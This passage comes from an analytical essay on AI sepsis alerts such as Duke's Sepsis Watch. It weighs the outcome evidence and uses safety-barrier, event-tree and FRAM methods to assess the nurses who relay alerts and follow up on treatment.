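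The available figures concern the sepsis bundle. According to Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis*, a project manager told a 2019 conference that an average of 28% of septic patients received the full bundle between 2016 and the third quarter of 2018, and that 63% did in the next two quarters. The institute also says that compliance with the three-hour part of the bundle has doubled since the launch.

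This comparison may exaggerate the improvement. The earlier figure is an average over almost three years, and care may have been improving during that time. In the six months just before the launch, 51% of septic emergency patients received the three measured items on time. That measure is narrower than the full bundle, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but 28% may be too low a starting point. The later period also includes October 2018, before Sepsis Watch went live.

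HIMSS, a health technology association, credits Sepsis Watch with reducing sepsis mortality at Duke Health by 31%. No published study appears to support this figure. A review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, reports that the tool improved bundle compliance, but the percentages it gives for antibiotics and blood cultures are from before the launch.

### Rapid response teams that receive every alert

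Other hospitals send alerts to rapid response teams without a nurse screening them first. RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey used the Epic Deterioration Index, a score calculated from 31 items in the EHR and updated every 15 minutes. When a patient's score passed 60, the system sent a notification to the rapid response team's phones. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports on a study of 23,132 patients at 11 hospitals in which deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the change.

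Pennic describes this as an 18% reduction in mortality after adjustment for risk, but the 18% refers to the odds of death. From a starting mortality of 23.1%, that would mean a fall to about 19.8%, or 14% fewer deaths. This is still close to Kaiser's result, but without remote nurses. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) more cautiously describes an association.

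With automatic notifications, the team evaluated only 37.5% of the high-risk patients, up from 25.3%. Some of the others may have been dying patients who did not want intensive treatment, or patients whose own physicians were already at the bedside. But someone probably decided which patients the team would see. If so, the hospitals still screened alerts, but had moved that work to the people who received them.

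Ward nurses at a hospital in Saudi Arabia used to measure vital signs, calculate a warning score by hand and call the rapid response team. Wireless monitors then began sending the scores directly to the team, so alerts no longer depended on a nurse's decision. Balshi, Al-Odat and colleagues (2022) report in *Tele-Rapid Response Team (Tele-RRT)* that after this change, the proportion of patients who needed resuscitation fell from 3.3% to 1.95%, and deaths on the medical wards fell from 5.4% to 4.0%.

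A calculation by hand can be late, and a busy nurse may hesitate to call, so bypassing the nurse could well have helped. But the hospital also replaced occasional measurements with readings at least every half hour, which might have saved patients even if the ward nurse had still made the call. The earlier period, which began in January 2020, included the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) also reports fewer deaths at a British hospital after monitors began notifying the rapid response team automatically, with 147 deaths among 2,263 patients, compared with 173 among 2,139 before.

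### Alerts that go straight to treating staff

Randomised trials of direct alerts have had mixed results. In *Electronic health record-based clinical decision support alert for severe sepsis*, Downing and colleagues (2019) randomised 1,123 ward patients at an academic hospital to usual care with or without an alert in the EHR. Within three hours, 35% of patients in the alert group had a new antibiotic order, compared with 37% of the others. Deaths did not differ significantly either.

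The SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia was far larger and found a benefit. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi and colleagues, 2024) reports that 45 wards at five hospitals turned on sepsis alerts in random order, five wards at a time. Among about 60,000 patients, those on wards with the alerts were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days. Staff also tested lactate and ordered fluids more often after an alert. The alert used a simple score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, so this result required neither deep learning nor a dedicated intermediary.

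NEJM Journal Watch summarises another successful trial, of an early warning system called CONCERN, in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. In units with the system, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, against 0.95% in the other units, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. CONCERN shows its score to the care team directly in the EHR, with no intermediary. But the score still depends on nurses' judgment, because CONCERN calculates it from what nurses record and how they record it, and a worried nurse tends to check a patient more often.

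COMPOSER, a deep learning model for sepsis at the University of California San Diego, sends its alert to the patient's bedside nurse. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues compared septic patients treated before and after the launch at two emergency departments, 6,217 in all (*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, 2024). Compliance with the sepsis care bundle was 5.0 percentage points higher after the launch, and the death rate was 1.9 points lower.

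This workflow has no dedicated intermediary, but a nurse is still between the model and the physician. Nurses reported telling the physician about their concern in only about 55% of cases, and Boussina and colleagues found that those patients got antibiotics sooner. Relaying the alert may have sped up treatment, or nurses may have spoken up about the patients who looked sickest, whom physicians would have treated quickly anyway.

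Outcome data on TREWS, whose users were content without an intermediary, have a similar problem. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams and colleagues, 2022) covers 6,877 septic patients whom the tool flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. All of these patients had an alert, so the study compares quick and slow responses rather than TREWS and no TREWS. A physician may have been slow because the case was confusing or the department was overwhelmed, and either could raise the risk of death. In May 2026 Bayesian Health, the developer of TREWS, announced US regulatory clearance for its sepsis monitor. *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous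 AI Sepsis Monitoring*, in Health IT Outcomes, calls the clearance the first for a continuous AI tool of this kind.

Hospitals can also automate follow-up. *Design and Implementation of a Real-time Monitoring Platform for Optimal Sepsis Care* describes a system that texted emergency clinicians when part of the sepsis bundle was missing. Clinicians did what the page asked in 125 of 327 instances (38.2%). No such figure exists for the Duke nurses' follow-up calls.

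| Study | Who receives the alert | Who screens it | Who follows up | Design | Deaths and treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escobar and colleagues (Kaiser) | Remote nurse | Remote nurse, then RRT nurse | Remote nurse | Staggered launch at 19 hospitals | 16% fewer deaths, no clear change in treatment |
| Kollef and colleagues | RRT nurse | RRT nurse | RRT and treating staff | Randomised by patient | No clear effect on deaths, fewer new antibiotic orders |
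| Health Data Management (Sepsis Watch) | RRT nurse | RRT nurse, with the physician | RRT nurse | Before and after | No published data on deaths, bundle compliance 28% to 63% |
| Pennic (RWJBarnabas) | Rapid response team | Nobody beforehand | Rapid response team | Before and after | Odds of death 18% lower, more team evaluations |
| Balshi and colleagues | Rapid response team | Nobody beforehand | Rapid response team | Before and after | Ward deaths 5.4% to 4.0%, more team visits |
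| Bailey and colleagues | Ward nurse manager | Ward staff | Ward staff | Randomised crossover of wards | No demonstrable benefit |
| Downing and colleagues | Treating staff | Treating staff | Treating staff | Randomised by patient | No clear effect on deaths or antibiotics |
| Arabi and colleagues (SCREEN) | Ward staff | Ward staff | Ward staff | Wards start in random order | 15% fewer deaths, more lactate tests and fluids |
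| NEJM Journal Watch (CONCERN) | Care team | Care team | Care team | Randomised by hospital unit | Deaths 0.55% against 0.95% |
| Boussina and colleagues (COMPOSER) | Bedside nurse | Bedside nurse | Treating staff | Before and after | Deaths 1.9 points lower, compliance 5.0 points higher |
| Adams and colleagues (TREWS) | Physicians and nurses | Treating clinician | Treating staff | Quick against slow responses | Deaths 3.3 points lower with a quick response |

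### Other explanations for the better outcomes

Patients did better after some alerts with an intermediary and after some without one, so an alert can work without an intermediary. The only randomised trial with a rapid response team (RRT) nurse, at Barnes-Jewish, found no clear benefit, while SCREEN and CONCERN found a benefit without such a nurse. These results don't show that direct alerts are better, because SCREEN and CONCERN both had about a hundred times as many patients as the Barnes-Jewish trial and could detect effects that it would have missed.

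Differences between models are another possible explanation. If a hospital buys a better model and hires an intermediary nurse in the same month, before-and-after figures cannot separate their effects. SCREEN's simple score shows that a sophisticated model isn't always needed, but we can't tell from it how much a better one would have added. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, describes a tool at a 255-bed community hospital that uses only six variables and credits it with contributing to lower sepsis mortality.

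A launch also brings training, meetings, managers' attention and weekly reports, all of which can improve care for a while. In an evaluation, these improvements would look like effects of the model, as would the extra vigilance that the calls prompted in some Duke physicians.

Before-and-after studies also pick up changes that would have happened anyway. Researchers can account for some of these by tracking similar wards without the tool over the same months. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026), a review of research relevant to nursing, describes a Canadian evaluation that did this. The hospital sent CHARTwatch alerts to its general medicine wards, and the researchers compared the change there with the change on specialist wards that had no alerts. This comparison removes trends common to all the wards, but it can't separate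 the tool's effect from the effects of everything else the hospital introduced with it.

An alert can also bias a sepsis study by changing who counts as septic. Suppose that before the launch, 15 of 100 septic patients die. The alerts then lead physicians to order blood cultures for 20 mildly ill patients whom they would previously have sent home, and one of them dies. If a culture makes them count as septic, the hospital now has 16 deaths among 120 septic patients, and mortality has fallen from 15% to 13.3% even though no one was saved. Kaiser avoided this problem by using risk scores to select patients in both groups.

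### Whether completing the bundle saves lives

Sepsis Watch reportedly increased bundle compliance, which benefits patients only if completing the bundle improves their outcomes. *Survival Benefit and Cost Savings From Compliance* (2016), an observational study at a single US health system, found better survival among patients who received every part of an aggressive three-hour bundle. But these patients differ from the others in ways that are hard to adjust for. Their sepsis may have been easier to recognise, or their department may have been quieter that day. A patient who dies in the first hour also has little chance of receiving the full bundle.

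*Association of a Care Bundle for Early Sepsis Management With Mortality* (2020) analyzed parts of the bundle separately in 6,404 hospital stays. Among patients who already had sepsis when they arrived, mortality was 7.6 percentage points lower for those who had a lactate test within three hours, though the confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 14.7 points lower. The test doesn't treat sepsis itself, but it could help by prompting treatment, or it could be a sign that someone was paying attention to the patient.

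The evidence that gives the most reason for scepticism concerns SEP-1, the federal reporting measure. Rhee, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*, studied 117,510 patients with suspected sepsis at 114 US hospitals before and after the measure began in October 2015. Hospitals immediately did more lactate tests. Use of broad-spectrum antibiotics continued its earlier upward trend, and the share of patients who died or went to a hospice did not change.

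Rhee and colleagues' result is good evidence that requiring hospitals to report compliance did not save lives. It is weaker evidence about the treatments, because the requirement did not speed up the growth in antibiotic use. If hospitals responded mainly by ordering more tests, the result is little help in judging whether a patient benefits from getting an antibiotic two hours earlier because somebody phoned.

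The value of a nurse's follow-up calls therefore depends on what the calls are about. A call about an antibiotic that a physician ordered but nobody gave could save a life, while a call about a repeat lactate test for a recovering patient mostly improves the hospital's score. Bundle compliance counts both patients as successes. It also does not measure what the nurse may have prevented, such as unnecessary antibiotics for a patient with heart failure.

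### Testing models at other hospitals

In 2022 the records company Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which 731 hospitals were using by August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). Its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it.

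The new model still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the PPV was 13% to 26%. To catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. The right threshold also varied widely, from a score of 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or swamp its staff with alerts. Wong and colleagues suggest that bedside nurses or team meetings could separate the true alerts from the false ones, but they did not test this.

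The Sepsis Watch model also performed well outside Duke. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, 2025) ran it on records from 205,005 visits in 2020 and 2021 to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960. The area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average PPV across all thresholds, was only 0.177 to 0.252, so here too most alerts would probably have been false.

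A validation like this can't show whether the nurses' work would succeed at Summa, because it ends once the model has produced a score. Suppose that a hospital has 100 septic patients and the model flags 60 of them. A nurse reaches the physician about 54, and the physician starts treatment earlier for 16. At another hospital, the same model flags 60 of 100 patients through a pop-up, and physicians treat three of them earlier. The two hospitals would have identical validation results, although more than five times as many patients benefited at the first. (These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the later steps at Duke.)

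The nurses' work can also affect a validation done while the tool is in use. When a nurse phones about a high-risk patient, the physician may order a blood culture, and Duke's criteria count a patient as septic only if one was ordered. The call can therefore cause a false alarm to be counted as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in their own study, though they found no significant change in how often sepsis occurred after the new model went live. Data from a hospital that has never used the tool avoid this problem but include no nurses' calls to study.

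### A trial that would isolate the nurse

A trial of having a nurse handle alerts would have to keep the model, the threshold and the training the same and change only who receives the alert. For one group of patients, the alert would go to a nurse, who would read the chart, phone the physician and follow up until treatment was complete. For the other group, it would go straight to the treating physician. Hospitals would have to give the second group the same number of extra nursing hours, for example as bedside care in the emergency department. Otherwise, any benefit might come from having another nurse on duty rather than from that nurse's work on the alerts.

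Two more groups would separate the nurse's effect from the model's. In one, an intermediary nurse would make the same kind of calls from a list produced by a simple score. In the other, the simple score would alert physicians directly. If the nurse's patients did equally well with either list, the calls would matter more than the deep learning model. If patients did well only with both the nurse and the deep learning model, neither would be enough alone.

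Randomizing individual patients would be difficult, because a physician who has just had a nurse's call about one patient may look harder for sepsis in the next. Hospitals could instead randomize whole weeks, so that each emergency department used every arrangement in turn. Some vigilance would carry over after each switch, so the researchers could leave out data from the first day or two. Staff would know which arrangement was in use, but reviewers who did not know could decide which patients had had sepsis.

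The computer would have to calculate every score silently in all the groups, so that researchers could compare patients who would have triggered the same alert. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, a trial of automatic bundle reminders, similarly limited its main analysis to patients for whom the system had generated a reminder, whether or not their clinicians received it.

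The main outcome should be death from any cause within 30 days, including after discharge. The trial should also count unnecessary antibiotics and delays for other patients who needed the RRT nurse. It should record details missing from Duke's weekly reports: when each alert appeared, when the nurse phoned, which alerts the nurse held back, and whether the physician agreed. These records would help show whether a benefit came from screening, persuasion or follow-up, though separating their effects properly would take further randomisation.

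Such a trial would be large but feasible. If 15% of flagged patients die under direct alerts, detecting a reduction to 13.5% would take about 8,500 patients in each of the two main groups. Randomising weeks rather than patients would perhaps increase that number by half. An emergency department like Duke's, with 21 flagged patients a day, would take more than three years to enrol enough patients, but ten such departments could finish in about four months. Including the two additional groups would double these times.

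A trial that measured only treatment could be much smaller. Before Sepsis Watch, 62% of septic patients in Duke's emergency department got antibiotics within three hours. To detect an increase to 70% from a nurse's calls, researchers would need about 550 septic patients in each group, before allowing for randomisation by week. At 14 septic patients a day, Duke could enrol both groups in less than three months.

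## Whether the nurses' work is a safety barrier, and why hazard analyses can miss it

Until someone runs such a trial, a hospital can judge its nurses' work by the tests that engineers apply to alarms and relief valves. Engineers at chemical plants can't wait until enough explosions have happened to compare death rates, so they decide in advance which devices and human actions count as protection.

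### Four tests for a barrier

A safety barrier is a function that stops a hazard from becoming harm or limits the harm. Sklet (2006), in *Safety barriers*, reviewed how several industries used the term, found no common definition and proposed a stricter one. Sklet defines barriers as means "planned to prevent, control, or mitigate undesired events or accidents", so somebody must have intended them at least partly to reduce risk.

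A barrier needs a defined function, preferably described with a verb and a noun, such as "stop engine", and that function has to affect the accident directly. Sklet classes anything that only helps a barrier work, such as the competence of the person who checks a job, as a risk-influencing factor.

A barrier must also be effective. *The CIEHF White Paper on Human Factors in Barrier Management* (McLeod and Randle, 2017) takes this to mean that it could prevent the harm on its own, in the conditions likely to exist at the time. McLeod and Randle point out that a strong wind can keep a fire from spreading to a fuel store, but no sensible company would rely on the wind blowing when it was needed.

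Independence means that whatever causes the accident does not also disable the barrier. Finally, someone must be able to check the barrier. McLeod and Randle want every control to have an owner, to be auditable and to be traceable to the organisation's management system. If a control passes these checks but is not also effective, independent and specific to the threat, they call it a safeguard, which is useful but should not be relied on. They would also demote a barrier that an organisation won't spend the time and money to check.

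Human actions can pass these tests. INERIS, the French national institute for industrial risks, rates them with a method called Omega 20. The method divides a human barrier into detection, diagnosis and action, and requires a response much faster than the accident develops. INERIS never assumes a person fails less than once in 100 occasions, and it gives no credit to a barrier that fails 10 or more times in 100.

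### Relaying, follow-up and filtering

At Duke, the hazard is that a patient with sepsis goes without timely treatment because emergency staff overlook the sepsis or don't finish treating it. Relaying an alert is meant to prevent this by making the physician reassess the patient, and following up is meant to prevent it by getting the missing treatment given. Duke planned both, so they fit Sklet's definition.

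Filtering does not fit so well. Holding back a doubtful alert cannot rescue a septic patient and may lose one. It helps such patients only indirectly, by keeping physicians willing to listen to the next call, so in Sklet's terms it is a risk-influencing factor. (It does act directly against a different hazard, the unnecessary treatment of people without sepsis.)

The nurse's habit of reading the chart before calling the physician falls outside Sklet's definition for another reason: nobody planned it. This is true even when the chart gives the nurse the one fact that persuades the physician. An engineer deciding what to rely on is right to leave out a habit that might disappear next month. But a manager who wants to know what the hospital would lose without the nurses needs the wider definition, which includes unmodelled barriers. These operate in practice but are missing from the hazard analysis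 or the safety documents.

Neither relaying an alert nor follow-up is effective alone, since the nurse can't order a test or give a drug. Engineers allow for this by dividing a barrier into elements. According to Sklet, an active barrier generally has a sensor, a decision-making process and an action. Here the model is the sensor, the nurse and physician make the decision, and the bedside staff act. The nurse who relays an alert is therefore one element of a barrier, and the test of effectiveness applies to all the elements together.

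The chain also must not cause accidents itself. If a persuasive call about a false alarm led to treatment with the sepsis bundle, the large volume of fluid could harm a patient who actually has heart failure.

### Shared data and the same physician

One objection to counting the nurse as protection is that the nurse and the model rely on the same record. If nobody has entered a falling blood pressure, neither can respond to it. The objection is strong when the model misses a patient, because without a card the nurse has no reason to call. It is weaker for false alarms, because the nurse also reads the notes, which the model does not search.

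Opening the chart also gives some protection against software faults. Sendak and colleagues report that Sepsis Watch was available 99.34% of the time during the six-month pilot, which leaves about 29 hours of downtime, and that on one occasion its data did not update. A nurse with the chart open could notice that the readings on the tablet were old. This check would not work if the EHR itself failed, because the nurse and the model both depend on it for data.

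The physician is a bigger problem for independence. In an example from INERIS, a tank overflows because its operator is unwell, so an analyst can't count on the same operator to notice and stop the overflow. At Duke, the physician who has to act on the nurse's call is often the one who overlooked the sepsis, and a nurse who defers to that physician's first opinion adds little to it.

INERIS's rule seems too strict here. If applied strictly, it would disqualify the whole alert path, yet people do correct their own mistakes when a colleague points them out. Sklet cites a guide to human reliability that counts it as independent recovery when a second operator detects an error and brings it to the attention of the first, who corrects it. A nurse fits that description if they have read the chart and found an untreated patient, but if they only read out a colour, their role is closer to that of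 an alarm.

Follow-up is more independent. It is meant to catch a dose or test that emergency staff have left out, and the nurse works elsewhere, with a timer and a list. The nurse doesn't have to change anyone's mind because the physician has already agreed to the treatment, but follow-up therefore doesn't cover patients whose physicians haven't agreed.

### Checking work that depends on judgment

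Nurses also respond differently, with some calling at once and others waiting for blood results. A hospital can't rely on a response whose quality it doesn't know. McLeod and Randle propose a written performance standard to address this. In their example, a crane driver must understand an overload alarm within one second and be able to stop the crane within three, without having to decide whether to stop.

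The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) gives 0.9 as the typical reliability of an operator's response to an alarm, assuming that the action is simple and well documented. A nurse's call to a sceptical physician is neither simple nor well documented. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*, a paper on alarms in the process industry, also lists nuisance alarms and floods of alarms among the things an analyst has to consider, and most of Duke's red cards were false. Yet the Process Improvement Institute (2026), a process safety consultancy, values human response because people can diagnose false alarms. Nurses are useful because they exercise this kind of judgment, but it also makes them hard to certify as a safety barrier.

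A standard for relaying alerts could still require a call within 30 minutes of a red card, name a second nurse to take over during a cardiac arrest, and count a call as successful if the physician reassesses the patient, whatever the physician then decides. An auditor could check the 30-minute limit by comparing the times of the red card and the call. Duke's weekly reports had no figures on calls, so by McLeod and Randle's criteria relaying was at best a safeguard. Follow-up came closer to being a barrier, because the reports did cover how many patients got each part of the three-hour bundle on time.

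### An event tree with invented figures

An event tree follows a hazard through a series of steps and gives each step a probability. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and usual care, with no alert, would treat 60 of them in time. The table compares a nurse with a pop-up for the same model. The 0.14 is the share of the old pop-ups that Duke's nurses did not cancel, which only roughly approximates the share that got anyone's attention. All the other figures are invented.

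| Step | Chance with a nurse | Patients remaining | Chance with a pop-up | Patients remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model flags the patient | 0.80 | 80 | 0.80 | 80 |
| Someone reviews the alert in time | 0.95 | 76 | 0.14 | 11 |
| The nurse reaches the physician | 0.90 | 68 | No call | 11 |
| The physician acts | 0.70 | 48 | 0.50 for this step and the next together | |
| Staff complete the treatment | 0.90 | 43 | | 6 |

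With a nurse, the alert path works for 43% of patients (0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.43). With the pop-up, it works for 5.6%. Usual care alone would miss 40 of every 100 patients. If each path works as often for those 40 as for the other 60, the nurse's path catches about 17 of them, leaving about 23% of all patients missed (0.40 × (1 − 0.43)). The pop-up catches about two, leaving about 38% missed.

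Improving the model would barely help the pop-up. Even if the model flagged every septic patient, the pop-up path would still work for only 7%, and 37% would go untreated. But this result depends heavily on the 0.14. Clinicians using TREWS, the sepsis tool with no nurse in between, evaluated 89% of its alerts. Replacing 0.14 with 0.89 would lower the direct alert's miss rate to about 26%, nearly as low as the nurse's. The event tree therefore supports having someone reliably attend to alerts, but that person need not be an intermediary.

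The nurse in this example earns no credit on INERIS's scale, where the lowest rating that earns any credit stands for a tenfold reduction in risk. Once the model has flagged a patient, the remaining steps fail 46 times in 100, and the nurse's own two steps, review and contact, fail more than 14 times in 100. But INERIS designed the scale for major industrial accidents, and missed sepsis is common. Cutting missed cases from 40 to 23 is too small a reduction to earn credit, though it would matter a great deal to a hospital.

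### When calls succeed for the wrong patients

The calculation assumes that calls succeed as often where usual care fails as where it works. What matters is only how often they succeed where usual care fails:

share missed = (chance that usual care fails) × (1 − chance that the alert path works when usual care fails)

Suppose that 36 of the 43 successful calls concern patients whom the physician would have treated in time anyway. The other seven concern the 40 patients whom the physician would not have treated in time, so 33 patients are still missed and the benefit falls from 17 patients to seven. If all 43 calls concern patients who would have been treated in time anyway, the benefit is zero, although the nurse's log still lists 43 calls that ended in treatment.

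Some of this probably happens at Duke. A physician whose own blood culture order turned the card black will agree with the nurse more readily than one who has dismissed sepsis. Follow-up may be different, because when nobody has given an antibiotic that the physician ordered, usual care has failed but the physician needs no persuading. If Duke's clinicians were right that most failures came after someone had recognised the sepsis, reminders may save more patients than first calls do.

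Crowding has a similar effect. Suppose half the septic patients arrive on calm shifts, when usual care treats 80% and the alert path works for 60%. The other half arrive on busy shifts, when those figures fall to 40% and 26%. The averages are still 60% and 43%, but staff now miss 8% of patients on calm shifts and 44% on busy ones, or 26% overall instead of 23%. An engineer would call crowding a common cause because it makes physicians overlook patients and also makes them hard to reach by phone.

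### Why an analyst might leave the nurse out

Analysts who start from a written workflow see the nurse's work as a step in the tool's normal operation. INERIS does not count activities that serve normal operation, such as loading a chemical into a reactor, as barriers. An analyst could easily put the phone call in the same category, and would then list ways the nurse might get it wrong, such as calling late or about the wrong patient.

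McLeod and Randle object to this habit of treating human error as a threat, because it draws attention away from the barriers that the error could defeat. At Duke, a hazard analysis done this way would list the errors a nurse could make with the software, but not the software failures a nurse could catch.

A good hazard analysis can avoid missing the nurses' work. INERIS requires analysts to visit the workplace, include the people who do the work in the working group, and compare work as imagined with work as done. Analysts who spent an hour with Duke's nurses would probably have learned that the nurses read the chart first.

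Some hazard analysis methods suit this sort of work better than others. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), an analysis of AI coding agents used inside a company, compares STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) with FRAM (the Functional Resonance Analysis Method). An analyst using STPA looks for control actions that could be unsafe and for gaps in the designed control structure. An analyst using FRAM looks for harm that arises from ordinary variation even when the controls work as designed.

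### "Relay alert" as a FRAM function

In FRAM, the analyst divides work into functions, draws each as a hexagon and describes it by six aspects. *Evaluation of cardiovascular fall risk assessment and managment in Dutch fall clinics* explains that a line joins two functions where the output of one matches the input of another. For the function "relay alert" at Duke, the workflow and interviews would supply roughly the following.

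| Aspect | Meaning | "Relay alert" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function | A red or black card |
| Output | What it produces | A physician who has reconsidered the patient and chosen a category |
| Precondition | What must be true first | The nurse has seen the card, read the chart and found out who the attending is |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up | A nurse free to call, a working tablet, a phone, access to the EHR, the physician's attention and goodwill |
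| Control | What regulates it | The rule to call about every card, the ban on nurses diagnosing sepsis, and unwritten customs about when to call |
| Time | Limits on timing | The four-hour prediction window, the bundle deadlines, shift changes and resuscitations |

Duke's written workflow gives the input, the output and the formal rules. An analyst could learn most of the preconditions, as well as the goodwill and the unwritten customs, only by watching or asking the nurses. Goodwill is both a resource for each call and an output of earlier ones. If a nurse phones too often with nothing new, the physician becomes less willing to listen to the next nurse.

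The method also shows how ordinary variations can add up. Suppose a card turns black at 4:15. The nurse waits 25 minutes for a lactate result, then another 30 because the physicians change shifts at five. By then the new attending is running a resuscitation and doesn't pick up the phone until 5:50. Each delay is reasonable, and nobody has made an error that an incident report would record, but more than half of the three hours allowed for the first part of the bundle has passed.

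FRAM is already used on work like this. *Participatory design of an improvement intervention for the primary care management* (McNab, Freestone and colleagues, 2018) applied it to possible sepsis in family practices. This produced a set of possible interventions, according to Roland's 2018 commentary, *Guideline developers are not the only experts*. *Patient Harm and Institutional Avoidability of Out-of-Hours Discharge From Intensive Care* includes a nurse's time to complete the documentation among the resources for discharging a patient, which a flow chart could easily omit. *Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems* used 28 observations of wound care to model the work before anyone built a robot to assist with it, on the grounds that developers often follow work as imagined.

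FRAM gives no probabilities, so a manager can't tell from the table whether goodwill runs out after ten poor calls or a thousand. An event tree does give probabilities, but it treats the phone call as a single step with a fixed chance of success. The two methods can be used together, and McLeod and Randle suggest using a FRAM analysis to find dangerous combinations of variations, then looking for controls that could detect and dampen them. For the card at 4:15, the control might be a second nurse who takes over any call still outstanding after 45 minutes.

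### Duke's Model Facts sheet

Duke documented Sepsis Watch more openly than most hospitals do their tools. Its one-page Model Facts sheet is laid out like a drug label, with sections on how the model works, its tested performance, uses and warnings. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) explains that the sheet should help frontline clinicians know when and how to use a model's output, and when not to.

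The version that Sendak and colleagues published in *The Human Body is a Black Box* gives two AUROC figures, 0.882 on older data and 0.943 on emergency visits in 2018, with prospective results still to come. It also warns, in one sentence, that the model gives no rationale for high scores and that users are expected to interpret its output alongside other clinical information. At Duke, that sentence covers all the work nurses do to read charts and find reasons that would satisfy a physician.

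The sheet says the workflow improved bundle compliance, but it does not describe the workflow's steps or how much staff time they take. It advises hospitals to stop using the model if staff raise concerns about its use, or if its performance deteriorates because the data or the patients change. It does not list losing the nurse who makes the calls as a reason to stop.

Later templates leave more room for such facts. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Model Facts* v2 label (2025) is for a US federal rule that requires AI products distributed by EHR vendors to disclose 31 attributes from January 2025. The template separates monitoring of the model from monitoring of the "intervention", meaning what staff do in response, and has a field for evidence that the intervention works. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI)'s *Applied Model Card* (2024) has fields for the intended workflow and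 primary users. A hospital could describe the nurse's whole job in these fields, or write only "RRT nurse reviews alerts".

Researchers often describe staff work only briefly. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review, includes a table of staff tasks that lists the extra work for one tool as "Review dashboard". For two tools that send alerts, the entry is "No".

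### Guidance on oversight and monitoring

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, and CHAI issued guidance on using AI responsibly. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* lists its seven elements, which include governance, quality monitoring and voluntary reporting of safety events. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* adds that hospitals should name who is responsible for monitoring and evaluating AI locally.

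The most useful recommendation for work like the Duke nurses' is to validate a model on local workflows as well as local patient data before using it. But *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary, notes that the guidance leaves many details to health care organisations. A hospital could satisfy the guidance by checking the model's accuracy every month, without counting the nurses' phone calls.

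The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which programs are not regulated as medical devices. One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA holds that software for time-critical decisions may not allow such a review, but has not defined "time-critical". Sepsis treatment is an obvious candidate because its deadlines are measured in hours. At Duke, the nurse could review the patient but not the basis for the score. The FDA's condition applies to the software and has little bearing on whether anyone calls the physician or follows up on the antibiotic.

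The European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight more directly. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, developers will have to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, avoid over-trusting them, and disregard or override their output. Hospitals will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the systems in use. A sepsis tool would probably count as high-risk. At Duke it would be hard to name the overseer, because the nurse saw the tool but authority over treatment lay with the physician, who did not see it.

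Oversight in this sense means catching the software's mistakes, which the nurses did when they checked a card against the chart. But when they found the right physician or followed up on a late antibiotic, they were making up for delays in the hospital after the software had been right. A hospital could comply fully with rules on human oversight and still have nobody doing this second kind of work.

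In *Artificial intelligence–enabled nursing surveillance for pediatric cancer immunotherapy*, Peng, Kou and colleagues (2026) recommend that nurses who use AI to monitor children during cancer immunotherapy record why they accepted, deferred or overrode each alert. They also recommend that hospitals test the escalation rules in simulations that include night shifts and low staffing. These recommendations are not based on a trial, but they would meet much of McLeod and Randle's demand that someone be able to audit the work.

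### How the software gets the credit

Monitoring usually focuses on the model because its performance is easy to measure. If the hospital in the event tree replaced its nurse with the pop-up, missed cases would rise from 23 to 38, but the model's accuracy figures would not show the increase.

The opposite mistake is to credit the software with everything that follows an alert. If the hospital with the nurse reports that "the AI saved 17 patients", it is counting the nurse's work as the software's. Sendak, Gao and colleagues criticise a version of this mistake, the tendency to treat a model's statistical performance as proof of clinical benefit.

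Credit for the 17 patients is hard to divide fairly between the model and the nurse because most of the patients needed both. Replacing the nurse with the pop-up would lose 15 of them, and removing the model would lose all 17 if the nurse had no other list to work from. Those losses add up to 32, almost twice the actual number of patients. A hospital should therefore report the result of the whole arrangement and describe it fully enough for another hospital to copy.

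### The case for leaving some work unrecorded

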